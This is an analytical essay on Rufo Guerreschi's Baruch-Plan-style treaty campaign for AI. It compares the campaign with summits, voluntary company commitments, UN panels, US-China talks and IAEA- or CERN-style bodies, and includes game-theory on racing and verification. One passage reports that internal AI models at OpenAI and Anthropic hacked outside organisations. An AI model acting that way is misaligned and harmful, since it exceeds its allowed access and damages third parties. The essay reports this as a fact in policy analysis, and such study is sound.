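# Rufo Guerreschi's AI treaty plan compared with other proposals for international AI governance

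## Guerreschi's treaty plan and how it changed from 2023 to 2026

Rufo Guerreschi is an Italian activist and former technology entrepreneur who campaigns for a binding world treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). He leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small nonprofit that links ten non-governmental organisations, including the protest group PauseAI and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. The treaty would create an international organisation with its own AI laboratory and the power to ban dangerous AI everywhere. Other proposals for governments to deal with AI together include regular summits, voluntary promises by companies, UN panels, an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a shared research laboratory, legal limits on computing power and an outright halt. Guerreschi's plan overlaps with several of these, but states would give up more authority under it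 than under most of them.

Guerreschi's goal has changed little since 2023, but his strategy has reversed. He first hoped that a few smaller states would start writing the treaty and that the United States and China would join later. He now thinks nothing will happen unless Donald Trump and Xi Jinping start it, and his coalition spends its time trying to reach people Trump listens to.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

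The coalition takes its name from a proposal that Bernard Baruch, a financier and the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented to the commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would control the world's uranium and thorium and would alone have the right to do research on atomic explosives. This monopoly was meant to make cheating easy to spot. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found one in anyone else's hands could call it a violation without having to determine its purpose. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

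Baruch also wanted to change how the UN punished violations. Its Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto a penalty. He asked for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but stressed that he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem".

In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) said that the Baruch Plan would have amounted to "nothing less than a federal and democratic ...", and that it failed to get past the vetoes of the five permanent members. Neither statement holds up well. "Federal" has some basis, since national atomic agencies would have answered to the plan's Authority where its work required it. But in his speech Baruch proposed no elections or parliament, and he asked for as little interference as possible with each country's economic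 plans. His Authority would have governed one industry, although he said he hoped its success would open the way to controlling other weapons.

Only the Soviet Union's veto mattered. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that ten members of the Commission voted for the plan at the end of 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The ten included the other four permanent members of the Security Council. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it there.

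The Baruch Plan probably would have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate in 1946, concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, calls the failure "overdetermined". Distrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two countries' interests clashed around the world. The plan was also lopsided. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans gave up little in the early stages and could withdraw with little to lose, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". By the middle of 1946, they argue, the US government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.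 They also think the formal veto Baruch fought over was probably worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been a threat of war.

Guerreschi treats the veto as the fault that a new treaty must repair. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, he and Savio present the Soviet counterproposal, the Gromyko Plan, as another offer of an agency free of the veto. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, however, Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto for all atomic matters and left penalties to each country's own laws. The American and Soviet governments were far from agreeing on a world authority, and better voting rules would not have brought them to agreement.

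### The 2024 design

Guerreschi's remedy was a constituent assembly, whose delegates draft a founding charter by majority vote. The charter takes effect once a set share of the participants ratify it. He was encouraged by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in March 2023 called the US Constitutional Convention of 1787 a "platonic ideal" for this kind of task. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), Guerreschi wanted states to settle the election rules by the end of 2024 and the assembly to meet in Geneva for two months in 2025.

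The 2024 outline of his Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, together with the essay by Guerreschi and Savio, gives the procedure in more detail:

1. About seven states from different parts of the world agree on the assembly's mandate and on the rules for electing it. Guerreschi likens their meeting to the Annapolis Convention of 1786, where five American states called for the convention of the following year.
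2. Other states join, and those that come early get temporary economic and voting advantages. The United States and China may join at any time, but the membership of either stays suspended until the other joins too.
3. The assembly meets. Citizens elect 20% of the delegates directly and a lottery picks another 5%, which presumably leaves governments to appoint the remaining three quarters. Each state's vote carries a weight based mainly on its population and its gross domestic product (GDP).
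4. Delegates adopt a charter by majority, with no requirement of unanimity.
5. The charter becomes binding when 65% of the participating states ratify it.

The weight for GDP is a temporary concession to powerful countries. Guerreschi justifies it by pointing to the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet connection. The new organisation would have to bring literacy and a connection to nearly all of them within a fixed number of years, and the weight for GDP would fall to zero over that period. The outline sets no ratio between population and GDP. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its output. If the two counted equally and every country took part, it would start with roughly 15% of the votes and end with about 4%, a decline that an American president would have to accept in advance.

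The charter would create one organisation with three agencies. An AI Safety Agency would set world standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI, from research to use. A Global Public Benefit AI Lab, a joint venture of states and companies with a budget of at least $15 billion, would build advanced AI that people can control. An IT Security Agency would certify computer systems that rival governments could trust for confidential diplomacy and for controlling the most advanced AIs.

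The IT Security Agency has the longest history of the three. Guerreschi worked on computer security before he turned to AI, and in 2023 he identified this agency with a certification body he had launched in Geneva in 2021. He justifies the agency by arguing that many nuclear treaties failed partly because the parties had no undisputed way to establish a breach. Governments can dispute an accusation of cheating if they don't trust the instruments behind it.

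### How far the American precedent carries

The 1787 procedure got around a unanimity rule. Under the Articles of Confederation, the earlier pact among the American states, an amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states, but the new Constitution needed only nine. Guerreschi's 65% threshold closely follows this, because 65% of thirteen, rounded up, is nine.

Article VII of the US Constitution established it only "between the States so ratifying the Same". Rhode Island sent nobody to the convention and stayed out until 1790. The union could wait for Rhode Island, but an AI treaty could not wait in the same way for the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are. If sixty states took part and thirty-nine ratified without either country, the charter would bind only those thirty-nine, and its ban on dangerous AI would not reach the companies most likely to build it. Majority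 rule stops a state from blocking an agreement among the others, but it does not make that state join. It would not have stopped the Soviet Union in 1946 from staying out of an agreement on nuclear weapons and building its own bomb.

In his 2024 keynote, Guerreschi granted that the safety aims require nearly all of the most powerful nations to take part. He argued that their approval should come at the end of the process, because asking for it at the start gives each of them a veto. He pointed to the International Criminal Court, which a coalition of NGOs and small states such as Trinidad and Tobago set in motion and which 124 states joined. The court is a fair example of how far small states can get without the great powers, but neither the United States nor China has ever joined it. His fallback, in the essay with Savio, is that a bloc without the superpowers would still have more leverage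 over them in trade and in safety rules. That seems plausible for bargaining over who shares in the benefits of AI, but the leverage would help much less in securing a ban.

The rule on suspended membership makes matters worse. It is presumably meant to keep the United States or China from capturing the organisation while the other is absent. But if only one of them joined, its membership would remain suspended. Each country would therefore have a new veto, since it could keep the other out by not joining, even though the plan set out to abolish five vetoes.

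Recruitment did not get far enough to test any of this. In March 2024 Guerreschi's association held talks in Geneva with the UN missions of four African and South American states with a combined population of 120 million, and a regional organisation's ambassador wrote to express interest. The founding summit slipped from June 2024 to November 2024 and then to spring 2025. The coalition's later list of what its money had paid for did not include a summit of states.

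### From seven states to two presidents

The route changed gradually. The 2023 essay already accepted that a few key nations, companies and intelligence agencies might have to move first on urgent safety measures. *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* said in July 2024 that the coalition would gather NGOs and then states. By about the start of 2025, the funding application *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* proposed winning over the leaders of the United States and China and, at the same time, building a critical mass of other countries. It listed the superpowers' competing interests and their "ideological superiority complexes" among the most likely causes of failure.

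On 30 January 2025, he still preferred the assembly to any deal between China and the United States. Guerreschi (2025) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that the world could not rely on the two countries to define the treaty, "even in the best case scenario". He argued that nobody outside the talks could judge their progress until a text appeared, and that other states would refuse to obey very strict bans and inspections they had not helped write.

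A year later he had reversed this approach. In an update from around the beginning of 2026, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI described "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". In a post of 17 February 2026, Guerreschi argued that a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would be useless without the United States and China. He argued that Xi was unlikely to accept a treaty that others led and Trump certainly would not, so it was "all in the hands of two men". Since Xi had repeatedly called for global AI governance, Guerreschi concluded that only Trump still had to be persuaded.

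The new strategy addresses the main weakness of the old one, which was that a treaty without the superpowers would not bind the companies that matter. But in the February post, Guerreschi does not return to the argument he had made thirteen months earlier, that other states will not obey rules they had no hand in making. If he was right, they will not obey a text agreed between two presidents either, and he gives small states no part in founding the organisation.

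Guerreschi aims to win over about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Altman and Pope Leo XIV. His main tool is a 356-page Strategic Memo, first published in this form on 30 December 2025 and revised in August 2026, which profiles more than fourteen people and sets out how to persuade each of them. It also covers enforcement of the treaty, including its ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Guerreschi interprets the profiles as showing that most of these people share humanist values with a religious or spiritual root and are privately uneasy about the AI race. The pitch to Trump himself appeals to his legacy. Baruch gave his speech on the day Trump was born, and Guerreschi promises Trump a place in history "worth 100 Nobel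 Peace Prizes".

In October 2025 Guerreschi toured San Francisco and Washington. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had expected 15 to 20 contacts and counted more than 85, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It published an open letter to Trump on 12 May 2026. Its draft programme for a June symposium in Rome, *The ASI Race*, asks whether the Vatican could help lead a treaty process. In September 2026 the coalition held a roundtable in Washington. It had hoped to frame the event so that the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office would send someone. After the roundtable, it turned the series into private consultations on what a US-China treaty would contain.

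The coalition has done all this with very little money. It reports $70,000 in past donations, $60,000 of it from the investor Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in mid-2026 it was told of another $45,000. Guerreschi cites Tallinn, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among several prominent people who independently raised the Baruch Plan as a model, and he says clearly that none of them belongs to the coalition. By autumn 2026 the coalition claimed "working channels" to four of its twelve targets, but it has not reported that any of the twelve has taken the treaty to Trump.

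### Objections on LessWrong

Guerreschi also posted his February 2026 appeal on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. One reader told him to use his influence to remove Trump from office. The reader argued that people committed to faster AI development were paying for Trump's AI policy and that the coalition could not outbid them. Guerreschi answered that removal was very unlikely, that Vance would take over if it happened, and that Trump had motives other than money. He linked to a list of 22 reasons why Trump might be persuaded.

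The reader then criticized the list, which argued in part that Trump needed a dramatic achievement because his approval rating was about 36%. The reader compared this to betting on a gambler because he is deep in debt, when the debt also shows how badly he bets, and added that Trump's record of rejecting treaties predicts more rejections. Guerreschi replied that low ratings make Trump easier for people he trusts to sway.

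The reader's argument is logically stronger, because a motive to change course is not evidence that someone will. But in September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing limits on AI even as Trump publicly rejected such limits. So his administration was not closed to all cooperation, though talks about guardrails fall far short of a treaty that gives power to a world body, and nothing links them to Guerreschi's campaign.

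Another reader liked the idea but doubted the team, arguing that persuading powerful people takes a particular talent, which the small circle of people who worry most about AI has not shown much of. Guerreschi answered with his biography (a wealthy upbringing, summers on Sardinia's Emerald Coast, years in Miami Beach, second place in Italy's national golf championship) and the numbers from his tour. These are some evidence that he can get meetings, but they don't address the reader's doubt about whether the team can change minds.

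Around September 2025, Guerreschi estimated that his campaign had a 5–15% chance of influencing Trump and that Trump, if influenced, had a 10–30% chance of succeeding. He put the overall chance of success at 1–3%, which falls within the 0.5–4.5% range that comes from multiplying the two estimates. He did not explain how he arrived at the 5–15% and 10–30% figures.

### Was nobody else trying, and was there only a year?

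At about the same time, Guerreschi wrote that no other organisation was targeting Trump's inner circle on AI. The February 2026 post is slightly more careful and describes "a nearly empty niche". Plenty of people were publicly making the same appeal to Trump, some before he did. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China as part of his legacy as a peacemaker, with checks probably based on tracking computing power. Jason Hausenloy, a safety researcher whom they thank for comments, followed in July with RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He asked Trump to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence, if necessary by threatening cyberattacks on data centres that broke the deal. His closing line used the phrase "Deal of the Century", which became the name of Guerreschi's campaign.

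The appeals became more common in 2026. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who heads the AI Policy Network, wrote *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* for Townhall in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. Beall had already met Communist Party advisers and directors of AI laboratories there. He wanted a "competition floor", consisting of one sentence in a joint statement that acknowledged shared risks and an official on each side to work on them. The United States would compete without restraint on everything else. The same month, the America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* held out the prospect of a Nobel Peace Prize. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "comprehensive" treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

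The claim that nobody else was trying is therefore wrong if it includes appeals to Trump for an AI deal with China, and Beall in particular has the kind of standing in Washington that Guerreschi is still looking for. A narrower claim may be true, since none of these writers asks for an organisation on the scale of Guerreschi's, and a public article differs from a private campaign built on profiles of a dozen advisers. It is doubtful that the narrower claim makes a better case for funding, because Beall's request was small enough for two presidents to grant in an afternoon.

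Around September 2025, Guerreschi also estimated that perhaps 12 months remained before the race became unstoppable. At the end of that period, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither agreement halts the race. Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and a narrower one possible, which is roughly what has happened.

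The estimate is hard to refute outright because no one can show that a race has passed the point where it could be stopped. Guerreschi does not seem to have held to it. By February 2026 he was describing a window that ran through 2027. That autumn, after the twelve months had passed, he was asking institutional funders for about $800,000 to cover the next eighteen months.

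## Summits, voluntary commitments, UN processes and US-China talks

Guerreschi's plan is needed only if existing diplomacy can't govern AI adequately, as he has argued since before the first AI summit. In October 2023, shortly before that summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, he praised the organisers for putting the loss of human control over AI at the centre of the agenda. But he complained in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* that they had reserved the meeting for "key" nations and Western companies, and that excluded countries would be less willing to obey the resulting safety rules. He dismissed the UN, the EU, the G7 and the G20 as "really just forums", saying that unanimity rules and vetoes kept them from even proposing what was needed.

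In the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), Guerreschi and his allies blamed "ineffective treaty-making based on unstructured summits and unanimous declarations". In his keynote that June, he acknowledged that the summits and the Council of Europe's AI treaty gave American allies a "direly needed technical dialogue", but he believed an American strategy to entrench US dominance was behind them. His *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, from the same month, calls both efforts "praiseworthy" but says they "fall massively short" on safety and on the concentration of power.

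Unlike a declaration, the Council of Europe treaty binds the countries that ratify it. But it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and would not stop a company from training a dangerous system.

Guerreschi's own attempt at a summit went worse than the summits he criticised. He postponed it in the spring of 2024 because only one of the seven interested states, a small one, had agreed to take part. "After all, how can you have a summit without states?" he wrote in the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*.

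### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley summit was less exclusively Western than Guerreschi had expected. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that China attended and, along with the United States, signed a declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". (MIRI is a Californian institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence.) The summit also set up a panel of scientists to write an International AI Safety Report. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the panel presented an interim version, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

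The summits changed direction in Paris in February 2025. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, describes how France rebranded the event as an "Action" summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The organisers moved discussion of the safety report to a back room, and researchers presented the companies' safety frameworks in nearby hotels. Vance told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety. The Times reported that the US had insisted the final statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The US still refused to sign, as did the UK, which found the text too vague on global governance and national security.

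In New Delhi a year later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a new scientific panel that he hoped would "make human control a technical reality", according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). Common Dreams reported that the American delegation opposed international rules. Guerreschi planned to attend, mainly to meet the heads of AI companies.

Guerreschi was right that the summits would produce nothing binding. His view that they served American dominance now looks weaker, because by the Paris summit the US was more interested in removing the substance from the process than in leading it. Ó hÉigeartaigh drew almost the opposite lesson. He wanted a smaller technical process about the security of the most advanced models, separate from every other AI issue, because any agreement needs American support and a narrow one is more likely to get it.

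### Voluntary commitments as a prisoner's dilemma

Around September 2025, Guerreschi wrote that a prisoner's dilemma guarantees that voluntary commitments will fail. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the table below, two AI powers, A and B, can each hold back or race. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are only illustrative.

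| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Either way, A gets 1 more by racing, and so does B. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so both still race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

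Verification can change the payoffs from racing and holding back. Suppose inspectors catch a racer with probability *p* and impose a penalty of *F*. Racing is then worth *pF* less on average, whatever the other side does, and holding back becomes the better choice once *pF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheating.

Repeated dealings also help sustain restraint. Suppose the game has a probability *d* each year of continuing for another year, and each side holds back until it catches the other racing, then races every year after that. If each side always catches cheating, holding back is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while cheating is worth 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is worth at least as much as cheating if *d* is at least one third. If each side catches cheating only with probability *q*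 a year, then *q* must be at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). That minimum is about 6% when another year is 90% likely, and 50% when another year is 50% likely.

This matters for AI because the winner of a race to superintelligence might never have to deal with the loser again. Guerreschi thought in 2025 that the race had perhaps a year left, which would make *d* small, so cooperation would depend mostly on inspection.

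Treaties, like voluntary commitments, can be broken when no one verifies compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has been binding law since 1975, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its first members, violated it by running a huge secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent a decade on a verification protocol until the US rejected the draft in 2001 (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). Guerreschi's design includes an agency to enforce the ban and another to certify trustworthy monitoring equipment. His treaty would succeed where voluntary commitments failed only if those agencies worked.

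The prisoner's dilemma also conflicts somewhat with Guerreschi's belief that a race to superintelligence probably ends in extinction or dictatorship. If he is right, the payoff for racing alone can't be 4, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. If that payoff is 2 instead, racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, but holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In it, each side mainly needs good evidence that the danger is real and that the other side will hold back too.

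The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning implies that the US decision depends on China's, whereas in a true prisoner's dilemma the US would refuse to pause whatever China did. Bessent may only have wanted an excuse, as the think tank's analysts acknowledge. But if he meant it, exchanging evidence and reassurance is worth more than Guerreschi thinks.

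### How far companies have held back

Most of the companies that made promises in Seoul published a framework by the Paris summit deadline, but several did not. Each company set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, and no outside body could enforce them, so a company could keep its promise without giving up much.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then asked the US government in a letter to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter, but by September neither had adopted a formal pause. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism"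 for coordinated pacing.

A company that slows down alone may achieve little even if it keeps its word. Suppose the leading company is one week ahead of its nearest rival and delays its training by six weeks. If the rival keeps going, the leader's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only one week, because the rival then reaches them first.

That would be a disappointing result, and it would support Guerreschi's conclusion for a reason he doesn't give. He expected companies to break their promises. But even a company that held back while others raced, which a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would not do, might make little difference on its own.

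### The UN's slower route

Guterres convened the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of 39 experts from 33 countries, in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), contains the best evidence for Guerreschi's complaint about exclusion. The report examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of Africa's 54 states, had joined none.

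The experts' remedies were much milder than his. They recommended:

- an independent scientific panel
- a policy dialogue twice a year
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build expertise in poorer countries
- a global fund
- a framework for sharing data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest

*UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) calls these "light institutional mechanisms". The advisory body did not recommend a new agency with powers to verify and enforce, but said member states might have to consider one if the risks became more serious.

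Two of the recommendations have become institutions. The General Assembly confirmed the 40 members of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. According to the panel's first report, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the US and 15% is in China. The report also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

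In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against "two days of scripted national statements". People who discussed the meeting afterwards with Tanner and colleagues had mixed but broadly constructive views. Several called it a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for global South governments to shape AI governance, but others found the talk abstract. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and the panel has three years.

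Guerreschi's objection that UN processes are slow and subject to veto is half right. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which created both bodies, but the Assembly can't bind its members. The dialogue held its first session about 22 months after it was recommended, far less than the decades Guerreschi speaks of. But at the doubling rate the panel gives, the tasks that AI agents could handle grew roughly eight- to fortyfold in that time.

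In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first. Most other groups, which included companies and civil society, put safety first. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to base a safety treaty on a majority of states. An assembly of the kind Guerreschi proposed in 2024, with governments sending most of the delegates, might well have spent its time on access to AI and postponed the ban.

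The case for the UN route is more modest than the ambitions Guerreschi measures it against. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concedes that the UN "cannot counter the technological dominance of the US and China" but argues that it can strengthen other countries' collective position. Ressa told member states that the panel was different from earlier meetings, saying, "It's not a summit. It's not a communiqué," according to a United Nations transcript. If the race is an assurance game, the players need a common account of the danger, written by scientists whom neither superpower controls.

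### From joining the UN to writing it off

Guerreschi once hoped to work with the UN. In 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative planned to form a caucus in the General Assembly and later ask it to admit the Initiative's new organisation to the UN system, with "full governance autonomy". He thought the Secretary-General's office, agencies and boards lacked the legitimacy to write a treaty, and he wanted to supply it. He planned to start outside the Security Council, arguing in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* that the Council had lost authority because many of its members had violated the UN Charter.

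By about September 2025, Guerreschi had given up on this. He grouped UN processes with voluntary commitments and national regulation. He estimated that traditional advocacy would cost $10–100 million and have about a 0.1% chance of success, and he put its expected value near zero. He estimated that his own campaign to reach Trump would cost $100,000–500,000 and have a 1–3% chance of success, and he called its expected value essentially infinite.

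These valuations contradict each other. If preventing extinction is worth an infinite amount, then a thousandth of that is also infinite, and the traditional route can't be worth almost nothing. With a finite value, the comparison at least makes sense, but the enormous advantage it gives his own campaign rests on guesses. By his figures, the campaign is 10 to 30 times more likely to succeed and between 200 and 30,000 times better per dollar.

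Guerreschi bases the 0.1% figure on the claim that no UN treaty has ever constrained the superpowers, but the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Diplomats negotiated it in the UN's disarmament forum in Geneva, and it required the US and Russia to destroy their declared stockpiles under international inspection, which both did. Neither country thought it needed those weapons much, so the convention is weaker evidence that a similar treaty on superintelligence would work.

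The 1–3% figure has even less support, since Guerreschi gives no data for the two estimates behind it. He also assumes that Xi will follow if Trump acts. If his figure for Trump's chance of success doesn't include the chance that Xi refuses, and Xi is 50% likely to agree, the overall estimate halves.

In 2023 Guerreschi wrote that his assembly would be worth attempting even with a 1% chance of success. With stakes this high, the same reasoning supports any plan that might work, including the assembly, which he later dropped. To choose between plans, he needed evidence that one was more likely to succeed than another.

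### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two governments Guerreschi now focuses on, have been discussing AI, but their talks have covered much less than he wants. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, and China confirmed that there would be an official dialogue. Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nothing had been signed by mid-September.

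The safety channel followed later that month, and Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about the pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

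*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping the talks small, with a regular exchange between technical experts on matters such as testing models for cyber and biological risks, and no bargaining or binding treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that an earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation turned to trade. Their model is the statement by Joe Biden and Xi later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither leader had to give anything up for because both already thought it was a good idea.

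That approach can build trust, and it is probably what the two governments can manage at present. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points to a practical obstacle to anything bigger, since neither country yet has an agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. But MacCarthy and Schonander rule out steps that one side takes only because the other does, and a prisoner's dilemma requires such steps. Their exchange would get each country to do what it already has reason to do. Talking might be enough if that includes halting superintelligence. Otherwise, the two countries will need inspectors and penalties, which nobody has put on the agenda.

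The US and China are building separate blocs, as Guerreschi feared in 2023 when he warned of "two opposing AI camps". By the summer of 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 had joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Guerreschi treats Xi's support for global governance as half the deal already done. That support now includes a plan to host the new organisation in Shanghai.

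The talks may sound closer to Guerreschi's treaty than they are. CBS News reported that the White House said in September the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so a promise about super intelligence could be about chatbots. The leaders discussed the subject in Shenzhen but did not go into a definition, which a ban would need first.

In early 2026, Guerreschi said a good treaty must reliably prevent superintelligence, prevent grave misuse, and reduce the global concentration of power and wealth. The US-China talks have touched on misuse but have set no limit on what either country may build. A deal that only kept other people from getting powerful models could leave power more concentrated than before.

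## An inspection agency or a shared laboratory: IAEA for AI, CERN for AI and MAGIC

If the United States and China agreed to limit what either may build, an international body would have to make sure they complied. Proposals for that body differ mainly in the powers they would give it. An "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect what others build but build nothing itself. A "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, would pool countries' money and staff to build advanced AI, while companies continued to build their own. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would also build advanced AI, and would be the only organisation legally allowed to. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people can do.) Guerreschi wants a single organisation with most of these powers.

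### Inspecting dangerous work or owning it

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch asked for. Countries own and license their own reactors. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a country cheats, the agency's board reports it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The board reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

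Baruch's 1946 plan drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which a panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department that March. The panel concluded that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. A country with its own enrichment plants and reactors would be most of the way to a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions, and its rivals would never quite trust their verdict. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, and the panel doubted that able scientists would take up police work. It wanted an international authority to carry out the dangerous activities itself and leave the safe ones to national governments.

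AI has both problems. The same chips can train a harmless system or a dangerous one, and most of the people who could tell the difference work for the AI companies. But the panel also assumed that the world wanted atomic energy, and therefore that somebody had to run the dangerous plants. If the world can do without the most advanced AI for a while, governments can ban it for everyone instead of choosing between inspecting it and owning it. Inspectors who found a forbidden training run wouldn't have to determine its purpose. The case for an international laboratory therefore depends on how soon people need the AI it would build.

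*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes splitting the work between several institutions. The IAEA for AI would harmonise and monitor national rules, which could include risk assessments and advance approval. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would control the spread of advanced chips, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would develop AI together. With separate agreements, a country could in principle accept inspections without joining the development partnership, a choice that Guerreschi's single charter does not offer.

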